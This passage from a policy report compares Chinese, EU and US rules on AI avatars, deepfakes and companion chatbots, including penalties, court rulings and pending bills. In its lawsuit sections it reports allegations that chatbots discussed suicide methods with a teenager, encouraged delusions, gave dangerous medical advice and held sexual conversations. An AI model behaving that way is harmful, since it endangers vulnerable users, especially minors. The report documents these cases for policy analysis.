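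Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, blocked most of the law in October 2024. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, but found the law far too broad, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It punished speech that might harm a candidate, even if no harm followed, and covered much more than defamation. He reasoned that candidates could answer a false video with more speech or use existing laws. He also found the required label unconstitutional, because it would force a comedian to overwhelm his own joke with a disclaimer.

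In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, but he based that ruling on Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents states from holding platforms liable for what their users post. He therefore didn't need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

His reasoning is weakest in assuming that replies can counter a deepfake. In the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky described earlier, people kept relying on a fake confession even after they received a warning and believed it. A candidate who answers a deepfake the day before an election may be too late to undo the damage. But this supports only a narrow law against realistic fakes, and California's law also covered a labeled joke.

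Minnesota's law is narrower in that respect. It makes spreading a deepfake to influence an election a crime only if the fake is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. In January 2025 a federal judge denied Kohls's request to block the law, because his labelled parodies fell outside it and he had no reason to fear prosecution. X challenged the same law that spring, and in June 2025 the satirical website The Babylon Bee sued over a similar law in Hawaii.

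States have a stronger legal basis for banning lies about how to vote. In 2018 the Supreme Court indicated that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, a political consultant sent thousands of voters calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and suggested they save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a law against disguising the origin of calls.

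### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

A human performer who speaks through an avatar has ordinary free-speech rights. The legal protection is much less clear when nobody chose the words.

So far people have fought over this mainly in lawsuits for damages. In the Florida case over Character.AI, a mother blamed the app for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". But she said only that she wasn't prepared to call them speech at that stage, and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, which left the question open.

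Duan and colleagues sensibly conclude that an AI company can't assume the First Amendment will defeat a claim about how it designed its app. But the ruling doesn't establish that a state may dictate what a chatbot says. A company writes instructions for its model, trains it to give some answers rather than others, and gives each character a personality, and all of these look like editorial choices. Users also have an interest in hearing the answers, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

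If output does count as speech, the American companion laws differ in how well they would survive:

- A notice that the chatbot is artificial is fairly safe, because courts give states more room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses.
- Limits on sexual content for minors are also fairly safe. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, without applying strict scrutiny.
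- New York's ban on chatbots that pretend to be a minor's friend is more exposed. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed only a correlation with aggression.

New York would probably answer that it regulates the product's design, not its message. Courts have some sympathy for this argument. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law against "addictive" feeds for minors, and doubted that an algorithm expresses anything if it only responds to what users click. But a companion chatbot is friendly through what it says, so its design is harder to separate from its message than a feed's is.

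The virtual-human draft applies the same content rules to an actor in a motion-capture suit as to a language model, so Chinese regulators don't have to settle these questions.

### Europe's middle course

The EU's AI Act bans systems that make sexual images without consent. For other deepfakes it requires disclosure, with a lighter duty for satire and art. Labelled content can still be illegal under other laws. Member states have their own laws on defamation and incitement, and a 2008 EU decision requires them to punish certain denials of genocide, at least where these are likely to incite violence or hatred. So Europe also forbids an avatar to say some things about history. Unlike "historical nihilism", the European offence concerns recognised atrocities and harm to their victims' communities, not a ruling party's reputation.

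European courts also apply a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict speech if the law provides for the restriction and it is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as protecting reputation. Judges weigh the speech against that aim, and they give political speech and satire great weight.

| What the avatar says | Virtual-human draft | United States | EU |
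|---|---|---|---|
| The political system should be overthrown | Forbidden | Protected, unless it incites imminent lawless action | Depends on national law; incitement to terrorism is a crime |
| The official history is false | Forbidden if it counts as historical nihilism | Protected | Lawful, apart from some denial of atrocities |
| A false claim about a product | Forbidden | Unprotected | Forbidden |
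| A sexually suggestive joke to adults | Companies must prevent and resist it | Protected | Generally lawful |

### A satirical head of government

Suppose a comedian publishes a one-minute video in which an avatar of the serving head of government solemnly proposes to solve the housing shortage by having citizens sleep in shifts. The words "AI-generated satire" stay on the screen throughout. The video contains no nudity, advertising or mention of voting.

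In China, the comedian would need the premier's consent to copy his face. Duan and colleagues report that the draft would also forbid infringing the premier's personality rights by vilifying or defacing him, and Tang mentions a ban on insult and defamation. Even without the draft, the authorities could treat the video as harming the national image. The label would help only against an accusation of fake news, because the other rules apply whether or not viewers are deceived. There is no exception for satire in any of the accounts of the draft.

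The video probably wouldn't stay up long enough for a lawsuit. Law describes how, in September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping discussing human lifespans of 150 years with Vladimir Putin. A WeChat user's private joke about it never reached the colleague he sent it to. If the comedian posted the video from abroad, the authorities could block it. A cybercrime bill would write such blocking into law and ban tools for getting around it, which Human Rights Watch (2026) considers a violation of the right to receive information across borders.

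In the United States, the comedian would almost certainly win. The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1988, after *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. A small note said it was a parody. The court ruled unanimously that a public figure can't recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, and the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Nobody would take the proposal about sleeping in shifts as fact, so the comedian probably wouldn't need the label.

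In the EU, the video would comply with the AI Act, and the comedian could use a less obtrusive label. The European Court of Human Rights would probably take his side too. In 2013 it ruled against France for convicting a man who had waved a placard at President Sarkozy's motorcade. The placard repeated a rude phrase that Sarkozy had made famous. The fine was only 30 euros and was suspended, but the court thought even this could discourage satire.

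National courts may be stricter with a video that people could believe. In November 2023 the German art collective Centre for Political Beauty published a deepfake of Chancellor Olaf Scholz announcing that he would seek a ban on the far-right party AfD. The video looked like an official address, and the announcement was plausible because politicians were debating such a ban at the time. The government went to court, and in February 2024 Berlin judges ordered the group to stop distributing the video. The government's case would have been much harder to make if the video had carried a permanent label and announced a less plausible policy.

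## Who is held responsible, and what can a violation cost?

China's draft rules on digital humans would let the regulator pursue several companies over a single avatar, but they cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Orders to stop a service and penalties under other Chinese laws can cost a company far more. The maximum EU fine rises with a large company's turnover, New York's penalty with the number of days a violation lasts, and California's damages with the number of people harmed. Most cases brought against chatbot companies rest on older laws about privacy, unsafe products and deception.

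### Four parties behind one avatar

Li reports that a service user would have responsibilities similar to a provider's for reviewing content, handling data and responding to risks. So if a shop rented an avatar that told a livestream audience a herbal tea cures diabetes, the shop, as the service user, couldn't leave all the checking to the firm that rented it the avatar.

The rental firm, as the provider, would have to act once it discovered what the shop was doing. Digital Policy Alert lists the possible measures: checking the user's identity again, issuing a warning, restricting functions and ending the service. If the risk is significant, the provider must immediately suspend or end the service, deregister the avatar and "eliminate the impact". It is hard to see how a rental firm could eliminate the impact of a broadcast that thousands have already watched.

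According to CTILS, the rental firm must also sign agreements with the shop and with technical supporters, such as the developer of the avatar's AI model. These agreements must set out each side's duties on content security and data. Chen describes the fourth party, the livestreaming platform, as a gatekeeper that must keep reviewing content and block violations promptly.

Chen also reads the draft as making whoever actually controls the avatar ultimately responsible. That principle works well if a shop employee typed the claim about diabetes. It works less well if the model generated the claim, because the shop chose the tea, the rental firm set up the avatar and the developer trained the model, but none of them chose the words. The draft mostly avoids this problem by giving each party its own duties, so the regulator can check whether each party met them without first deciding which one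 is ultimately responsible.

The companies still have to decide who pays. Huang advises retailers to use the supply contract to settle who guarantees that the performer's consent is genuine and still valid, who takes an avatar offline in an emergency, who helps with requests for logs, and what compensation a supplier owes if it breaks its promises.

A retailer's own obligations also depend on where it uses the avatar. Huang writes that on a platform such as Douyin, the retailer can rely to some extent on the platform's licences and account system. On its own website or app, it has to consider website registration, algorithm filing and China's grading system for network security. If it lets customers create their own avatars, it may also need a telecoms licence.

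### Logs, complaints and algorithm filing

Digital Watch notes that providers and users would both have to keep logs, and Huang adds that they must assist inspectors. The logs could show whether an employee or the model produced the claim about the herbal tea.

CTILS says that providers must set up channels for complaints and reports and process these promptly, whereas Mondaq's note assigns this duty to platforms. CTILS also raises a concern about how the complaint system and the emergency powers would fit with the Civil Code. Under the Code, a platform that receives a complaint about infringing content must forward it to the user who posted the content and take necessary measures. The user can reply with evidence that the content is lawful. A provider that has to suspend an avatar immediately may do so before the user has a chance to reply.

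Where the draft requires algorithm filing, both providers and technical supporters would have to file. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the draft applies here, a company has ten working days after launch to submit details through the CAC's online system, including the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's own assessment of it. The company must also report changes within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of ending the service. A shop that only rents an avatar would not have to file.

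### Warnings first, then small fines

Article 24 of the draft sets out three levels of penalty, according to CTILS:

1. The regulator can issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the violation by a deadline.
2. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000).
3. If the violation endangers people's life or health and has harmful consequences, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

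The third level could apply if a viewer with diabetes stopped taking insulin because of the avatar's advice and fell ill.

These amounts match the State Council's limits for departmental rules. Since 2021, those limits have been 100,000 yuan in general and 200,000 yuan for violations that endanger life, health or financial security and cause harm. Latham & Watkins report that the interaction measures, which are already in force, use the same scale.

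CTILS mentions no multiplier for the number of days, the number of users or the company's turnover, so a platform with hundreds of millions of users would face the same maximum fine as a student who makes avatars at home.

### Why other penalties may matter more

A suspension stops both the violation and the company's income, so the company can't treat it as a small business expense. Under the interaction measures, the authorities can suspend new registrations or the related service as part of an order to correct a violation, before they impose any fine. App stores must also act against companion apps that break the measures, and may have to remove them.

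Latham & Watkins explain that the penalties in the interaction measures apply only if other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, specify none. According to Mondaq's note, heavier penalties under other laws, such as telecoms and consumer protection law, will probably remain available for virtual humans too.

The Personal Information Protection Law probably poses the greatest risk to a company that copies real people. *简评《关于修改〈中华人民共和国网络安全法〉的决定（征求意见稿）》*, a 2022 note by Duan, Cai and Jin of the law firm Han Kun, cites that law's Article 66 as the model for a proposed ceiling on Cybersecurity Law fines of 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. Responsible individuals can be fined up to one million yuan and banned from holding certain posts. These maximums apply to serious violations. In July 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion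 yuan for violating the Personal Information Protection Law and two other laws.

In 2022, the CAC proposed raising the Cybersecurity Law's fines to the same level. The amended law, in force since January 2026, sets a lower maximum of 10 million yuan for companies that fail to stop banned content with especially serious consequences. For false advertising, the Advertising Law sets a fine of three to five times the advertising cost. If that cost cannot be calculated, the fine ranges from 200,000 yuan, which is the maximum under the virtual-human draft, to one million yuan.

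Developers can also go to prison. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat for producing obscene material for profit, because the app's chatbots had sexual conversations with users. One received four years and the other 18 months. Both appealed, and a higher court began hearing the case in January 2026.

The July 2026 draft of the general internet regulation would add a blacklist. According to state television, the authorities could restrict or ban companies on it from providing internet services. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the broadcaster that this would help against offenders who repeatedly reopen under a new company name. The draft would also add powers to limit what an account can do and to stop a service from registering new users, according to the official summary carried by Yicai, a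 business news outlet. Since the State Council would issue this regulation, it would rank above the virtual-human draft.

### Fines and damages in the EU and the US

Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets a maximum fine of 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the transparency duties in Article 50. The higher amount applies to most companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. Breaking the bans on harmful manipulation or on exploiting children's vulnerability can cost up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover.

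The authority must consider how long the violation lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. It must also consider whether the company acted deliberately and whether it cooperated. These factors influence the fine but don't raise the maximum.

The AI Act doesn't let users claim damages simply because a notice was missing, though consumer organisations can bring collective actions over violations. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It will let victims claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving that the maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume this in some technically complex cases.

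In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the companion law. A court can order the operator to stop and can impose a civil penalty of up to $15,000 for each day of violation. The money goes into a suicide prevention fund. Penalties under the state's law on synthetic performers in advertising are much lower, at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

California's SB 243 gives users a *private right of action*, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public authority. Someone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can seek actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as an order to stop the violation and reasonable lawyers' fees. The fees matter because few lawyers would otherwise take a $1,000 case. Oregon's law also provides for $1,000 per violation, and Washington lets users sue under its general consumer protection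 law.

### A missing notice, 30 days and 10,000 users

Suppose a company with 2 billion euros in turnover runs a romantic companion chatbot with a human face. For 30 days, it fails to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and 10,000 people are affected. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The turnover is worldwide and for the previous financial year, and the company is not a small or medium-sized one.
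- The company both developed and runs the service.
- Each row of the table is a separate case with 10,000 adult users in that jurisdiction.
- The chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, because otherwise California requires no notice for adults.
- The EU authority and the New York court impose the maximum.
- New York's attorney general proves a violation on all 30 days, and the court counts days rather than users.
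- In California, all 10,000 users sue and prove an injury, nobody's actual damages exceed $1,000, and the court counts one violation per user.
- China has adopted the virtual-human draft unchanged, the case is serious, nobody's life or health suffers, and no other law sets a heavier penalty.

The last column repeats the calculation for a start-up with 2 million euros in turnover and the same number of users.

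| Law | Calculation for the large company | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 3% of 2 billion euros | 60 million euros | 60,000 euros |
| California SB 243 | 10,000 × $1,000 | $10 million, plus lawyers' fees | $10 million, plus lawyers' fees |
| New York companion law | 30 × $15,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Virtual-human draft | Fixed maximum | 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) | 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) |

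The missing notice would also violate the interaction measures, but under China's Administrative Penalty Law, the authorities can't fine a company twice for the same act. If the company added the notice after a first warning and the case wasn't serious, it would pay no fine.

If Chinese regulators suspended the chatbot for 30 days, and it brought in a tenth of the large company's turnover, the company would lose about 16.4 million euros in sales, more than a thousand times the Chinese fine.

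California's figure is the least certain. If a court counted a separate violation for each user on each day, the total would be $300 million. If only 500 users sued and proved an injury, it would be $500,000. A missing notice may not have injured people who knew they were talking to software. Many companies' terms also require users to arbitrate claims individually, which can prevent a class action. But California's attorney general could separately seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

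The start-up's maximum EU fine falls a thousandfold with its turnover, but California's damages would be more than four times its yearly turnover at recent exchange rates. A small company with many users therefore faces a greater financial risk from California users' claims than from EU fines, while the reverse is probably true for a giant.

### China's campaigns against AI abuse

The CAC has already acted against avatars without the virtual-human draft. By early September 2026, a national campaign against abuses of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items, according to Xinhua. The authorities had also acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Some accounts had made digital humans for false sales promotion and misled elderly people. In other cases, chatbot characters on companion-style services produced sexual content. Companies that refused to correct such violations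 faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

The totals cover every kind of AI abuse in the campaign, from fake disaster footage to vulgar remakes of classic novels, so they don't show how many cases involved avatars.

A second announcement, in November, covered impersonation of public figures. Xinhua reported that platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts. Some accounts had used celebrities' faces and cloned voices, or pictures of celebrities' relatives, to sell goods. Others had spread a false rumour that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease.

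The CAC wrote that the accounts in these examples were dealt with "according to law and agreement" (依法依约). The agreement is the platform's contract with its users, which lets the platform close an account without a formal government penalty. Closing an account this way is quick, and it probably deters small sellers more than a distant possibility of a fine. But the announcement doesn't specify which accounts the platforms closed and which they restricted, or how anyone could appeal.

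Platforms including Douyin, Weibo and Taobao have expanded their databases of faces and voiceprints to find more violations. A platform needs data on a person's face to recognise a copy of it, so protecting people from unauthorised avatars involves collecting more of the biometric data used to make them.

### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied only since August 2026, so Europe's main penalty against a companion company comes from data protection law. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, 5 million euros. It found that Luka lacked age checks, had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, and had given users an inadequate privacy notice. It opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

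The maximum fine for such violations is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so Luka's fine was at most a quarter of what the authority could have imposed. The order to stop processing Italian users' data took effect immediately in February 2023, and the fine came more than two years later. As in China, ordering a service to stop was a much faster remedy than imposing a fine.

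### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia filed the Florida case against Character.AI in October 2024, after the suicide of her son Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms, including any payments.

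Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, accusing it of endangering children. A settlement with families doesn't prevent such a suit, because a state sues on behalf of the public.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their 16-year-old son and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI denies causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over severe delusions or other psychological harm.

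Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy. The company was also still facing more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

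The companion laws don't limit what companies may owe in these suits. A family that wins a product-liability case can recover far more than $1,000, and a jury may add punitive damages. The claims would also survive if a federal override of state AI laws removed only the companion statutes. But families have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is difficult when the person was already ill or unhappy. A user suing under SB 243 has to show only a violation and some injury from it.

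### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began with a study. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC can publish its findings or use them to open a case, but the study itself does not result in fines.

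In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiry extends beyond companion chatbots, and it does not establish that either company broke the law.

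The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It first has to obtain an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. It can seek penalties without a prior order if a company breaks a specific federal rule, such as the duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours.

### Does the draft treat small firms unfairly?

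CTILS criticises the Chinese draft as "one-size-fits-all". Large platforms already have filters and human reviewers because earlier rules required them, but a small platform would have to buy or build these systems. CTILS would prefer tiers like those in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts the heaviest duties on the largest platforms and exempts small companies from many of them. It also suggests introducing the rules gradually and reviewing them as the technology changes.

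Article 15 of the draft calls for technical capacity and staff in proportion to the size of the business, as both Huang and CTILS itself report. A studio with three employees would not need a moderation department as large as Douyin's. This answers much of the objection, since reviewers are among the largest costs.

But the other duties are no lighter for smaller companies. A small provider still needs logs, a complaints channel, contracts with suppliers and users, and possibly an algorithm filing. The phrase "in proportion" doesn't specify how many reviewers are enough. The fines aren't scaled to company size either, so a 100,000 yuan fine could close a small studio but would hardly affect a large platform.

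Chen proposes varying the rules by risk instead of size. He would require licences and full audits for avatars used in medical diagnosis or financial trading, and would supervise those used in entertainment and basic customer service mainly after they start operating. For emotional AI, Dong and Wang suggest a prior risk assessment and separate duties for companies that serve the public directly and those that only supply the technology.

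Chen's approach fits the harm better. A one-person business can clone a doctor's face and sell fake medicine to thousands of people, so a general exemption for small firms would protect some of the worst offenders. The labelling and consent rules should apply to everyone, and adding the words "digital human" to a screen costs very little. Staff, audits and filings are expensive, and a two-person studio whose cartoon avatar reads bedtime stories shouldn't face the same requirements for them as a company whose avatars give medical advice.

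## Was the draft a crackdown on AI harms found in America, as Futurism said?

Joe Wilkins, a correspondent for the American technology site Futurism, presented the virtual-human draft as protection that Americans need and are unlikely to get. He summarised its main consumer rules fairly well. But the draft did not take effect "soon", and it would not cover most of the chatbots behind the American deaths he had in mind. He also left out state laws that already applied to companion-chatbot companies when he wrote. His doubts about the federal government have proved more accurate, although Congress has done more than he expected.

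### What Wilkins wrote

Wilkins wrote *China Cracking Down on the Types of AI That Are Tearing America Apart* while the draft was open for comment in April and early May 2026. He reports that China would require prominent "digital human" labels, keep "virtual intimate relationships" away from under-18s and forbid copies of real people without their consent. He contrasts this with the United States, where he sees rampant deepfakes and people who died after forming relationships with AI. He thinks American courts have been slow to hold companies accountable, and that strict federal rules are "probably an extreme longshot" under the current administration because the technology industry and allies of the Trump family are funding political committees.

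He makes the consent rule sound newer than it is, since the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law already restrict such copies. He also writes that the rules must "pass" a rigorous comment period, which wrongly implies that the public could reject them. The CAC collects the comments and decides for itself what to change.

### Did the rules arrive "soon"?

The draft had not been finalised eight months later, so the permanent "digital human" label, which Wilkins mentions first, is still only a proposal. But much of what he expected was already Chinese law or soon became law through other texts. Labels on AI-made content had been compulsory since September 2025. The ban on virtual partners for minors took effect on 15 July 2026 under the interaction measures, which don't depend on the draft. Wilkins was therefore roughly right about the timing of that ban, but he attributed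 it to the wrong law.

CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, made the same prediction on 10 April. Both accounts use the word "soon" and refer to "programs that could harm children or lead to addiction", so one writer probably borrowed from the other. If Wilkins borrowed from CGTN, his confidence about the timing came from there too.

### How sharp was the contrast with the United States?

When Wilkins wrote, New York's companion law had been in force for about five months and California's SB 243 for more than three months. Both required companies to have a protocol for suicidal users. The Chinese draft was not binding and, if adopted, would apparently only have encouraged providers to help such users.

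Wilkins knew that states were regulating AI. After President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, Wilkins called those laws "basically the last line of defense for kids" in *Trump Orders States Not to Protect Children From Predatory AI* and named measures in California, Utah, Illinois and Nevada. The article on China mentions none of these measures, so a reader could easily conclude that American children had no legal protection from chatbots.

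The draft also would not have covered the harms in the lawsuits he cites, because they involve ChatGPT, which people mostly use by typing. The interaction measures are the better comparison, but they might not cover a general assistant either.

Some of the contrast is real. In April 2026, Americans had no nationwide right to refuse a digital copy of themselves, and California still allowed romantic companion chatbots for teenagers. Children in states without a law on companion chatbots had little specific protection. Wilkins could have accurately criticized Washington by writing that China was proposing national rules where America had only a few state ones.

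The gap has since narrowed. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill to bar companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (*New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, Tech Times, 2026). The maximum for one violation is close to the highest fine in the Chinese draft.

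Ambrose would dispute Wilkins's premise that stricter is better. She argues that legislators are copying age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media laws, where they didn't work. She also argues that differing state rules would burden companies without protecting children much. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her objection to bans applies equally to the Chinese rule that Wilkins admires, because a ban on virtual partners also depends on finding out who is a child.

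### Were the courts slow?

Wilkins counts eight lawsuits against OpenAI as of January 2026, five of them involving suicide. That total matches the Raine family's case plus the seven that followed in November 2025. None had produced a verdict when he wrote, so "slow" is a fair description, though the oldest case was only about eight months old. He doesn't mention that Character.AI and Google had agreed in January to settle with several families, 15 months after the first of them sued.

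The Chinese draft would do little to speed up claims for damages. Wilkins quotes the draft's sentence on liability, which leaves punishment and compensation to existing laws. A Chinese family would therefore still have to sue, probably under the Civil Code, and prove its case. Wilkins doesn't mention that the draft caps fines at 200,000 yuan, so a reader who has just learned about five suicides may imagine much heavier penalties.

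### The executive order and its exception for children

The executive order of December 2025 is the best evidence for Wilkins's pessimism about Washington. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out its text. The order uses several methods against state AI laws:

- The Attorney General must create a task force whose only job is to challenge them in court.
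- The Commerce Department must list the "onerous" ones, and states on the list lose access to some of the remaining money from a federal broadband programme.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output.
- Two White House advisers must draft a recommendation for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

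Overriding state law in this way is called *pre-emption*. The order's exception for child safety is narrow. Section 8(b) forbids the advisers to recommend pre-empting otherwise lawful state child-safety laws, but it limits only that recommendation. Nothing in the section on the task force prevents the Attorney General from suing over a law that protects children.

For example, the Justice Department could argue that a state's required chatbot notice violates the First Amendment, since the order tells the Commerce Department to look for unconstitutional disclosure requirements. Such a suit would probably fail against a simple factual notice, but the exception wouldn't prevent the suit. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the order doesn't keep the administration's promise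 to exempt child-safety laws. That is right about lawsuits, but the order's text does exempt those laws from the recommendation to Congress.

Wilkins's December article doesn't mention the exception. Its headline is also wrong, because the order doesn't instruct states to do anything and a president can't repeal their laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the order. The administration can sue, withhold some money and lobby Congress, but the state laws stay in force unless a court or Congress intervenes.

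### Three more attempts at pre-emption

Congress had already refused twice to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* attributes both refusals to a severe backlash from child-safety advocates, artists and state legislators, and describes the order's promise to protect children as a concession to them.

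The administration tried again on 20 March 2026, when it published a framework for legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the administration was negotiating with Congress in June. Congress would block state AI laws in return for federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas, including the NO FAKES Act. Free speech groups objected.

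This offer complicates Wilkins's account, because an administration opposed to every kind of AI rule would not have offered to support a national right over one's face and voice. President Trump had also signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on deepfakes, less than a year before Wilkins wrote. But if the deal offered in June had covered companion laws, Californians could have lost their right to sue a companion company under SB 243.

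On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on the policy statement required by the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that, under the proposed statement, federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted. EPIC replied that the Commission has no such power. Colorado's law covered discrimination by algorithms, not companion chatbots. The state had already replaced it with a weaker version in May, before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. A lawsuit can therefore lead to a weaker state law without a judgment if legislators become afraid to defend the law or already wanted to change it.

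By late November 2026, none of these attempts had become a statute. The bills in Congress had also narrowed. A House draft in June would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Broadband Breakfast calls the leading bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly preserves state protections for minors. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad override even less likely.

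### The federal bills on companions and deepfakes

Wilkins expected little from Congress, but in June the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill would require parental controls for AI chatbots, games and messaging. Under a compromise between the parties, states could pass stricter laws.

The Senate's proposal is tougher than the House bill. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that includes privacy safeguards and "family accounts", through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The package would also impose a "duty of care" on social media companies, a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The House bill has no such duty, and Law360's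 *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House bill "toothless". The two chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn.

Several other bills deal with companions or deepfakes more directly. The one closest to China's ban, introduced by Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted in July, would forbid chatbots to have romantic interactions with children or encourage self-harm, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The SAFE KIDS Act, by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, is partly a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A deepfakes bill would make platforms remove AI-made images of people who hadn't licensed them, according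 to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

| Bill | Main rule on companions or deepfakes | Latest step reported |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors; age verification | Introduced in October 2025 |
| KIDS Act | Parental controls for chatbots | Passed the House on 29 June 2026 |
| Senate Commerce package | Family accounts and privacy safeguards for chatbots | Approved in committee on 5 August 2026 |
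| SAFE KIDS Act | Federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Kim–Husted bill | No romantic interactions with children | Introduced in July 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Right to sue over sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |
| Deepfake removal bill | Platforms must remove unlicensed AI images of people | Approved in committee in June 2026 |

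This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so time is short. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that supporters of online safety laws hoped in November to attach some of them to the annual defence bill. The measure she describes would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, but it isn't about companion chatbots. The House hadn't taken up the DEFIANCE Act by 17 November.

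No federal law on companion chatbots exists, as Wilkins predicted. He was about right to call "strict, Chinese-style" rules an "extreme longshot", since neither the House bill nor the Senate package, as reported, would ban AI girlfriends for minors. The phrase was too strong for parental controls, which one chamber has passed and a committee of the other has approved with no votes against.

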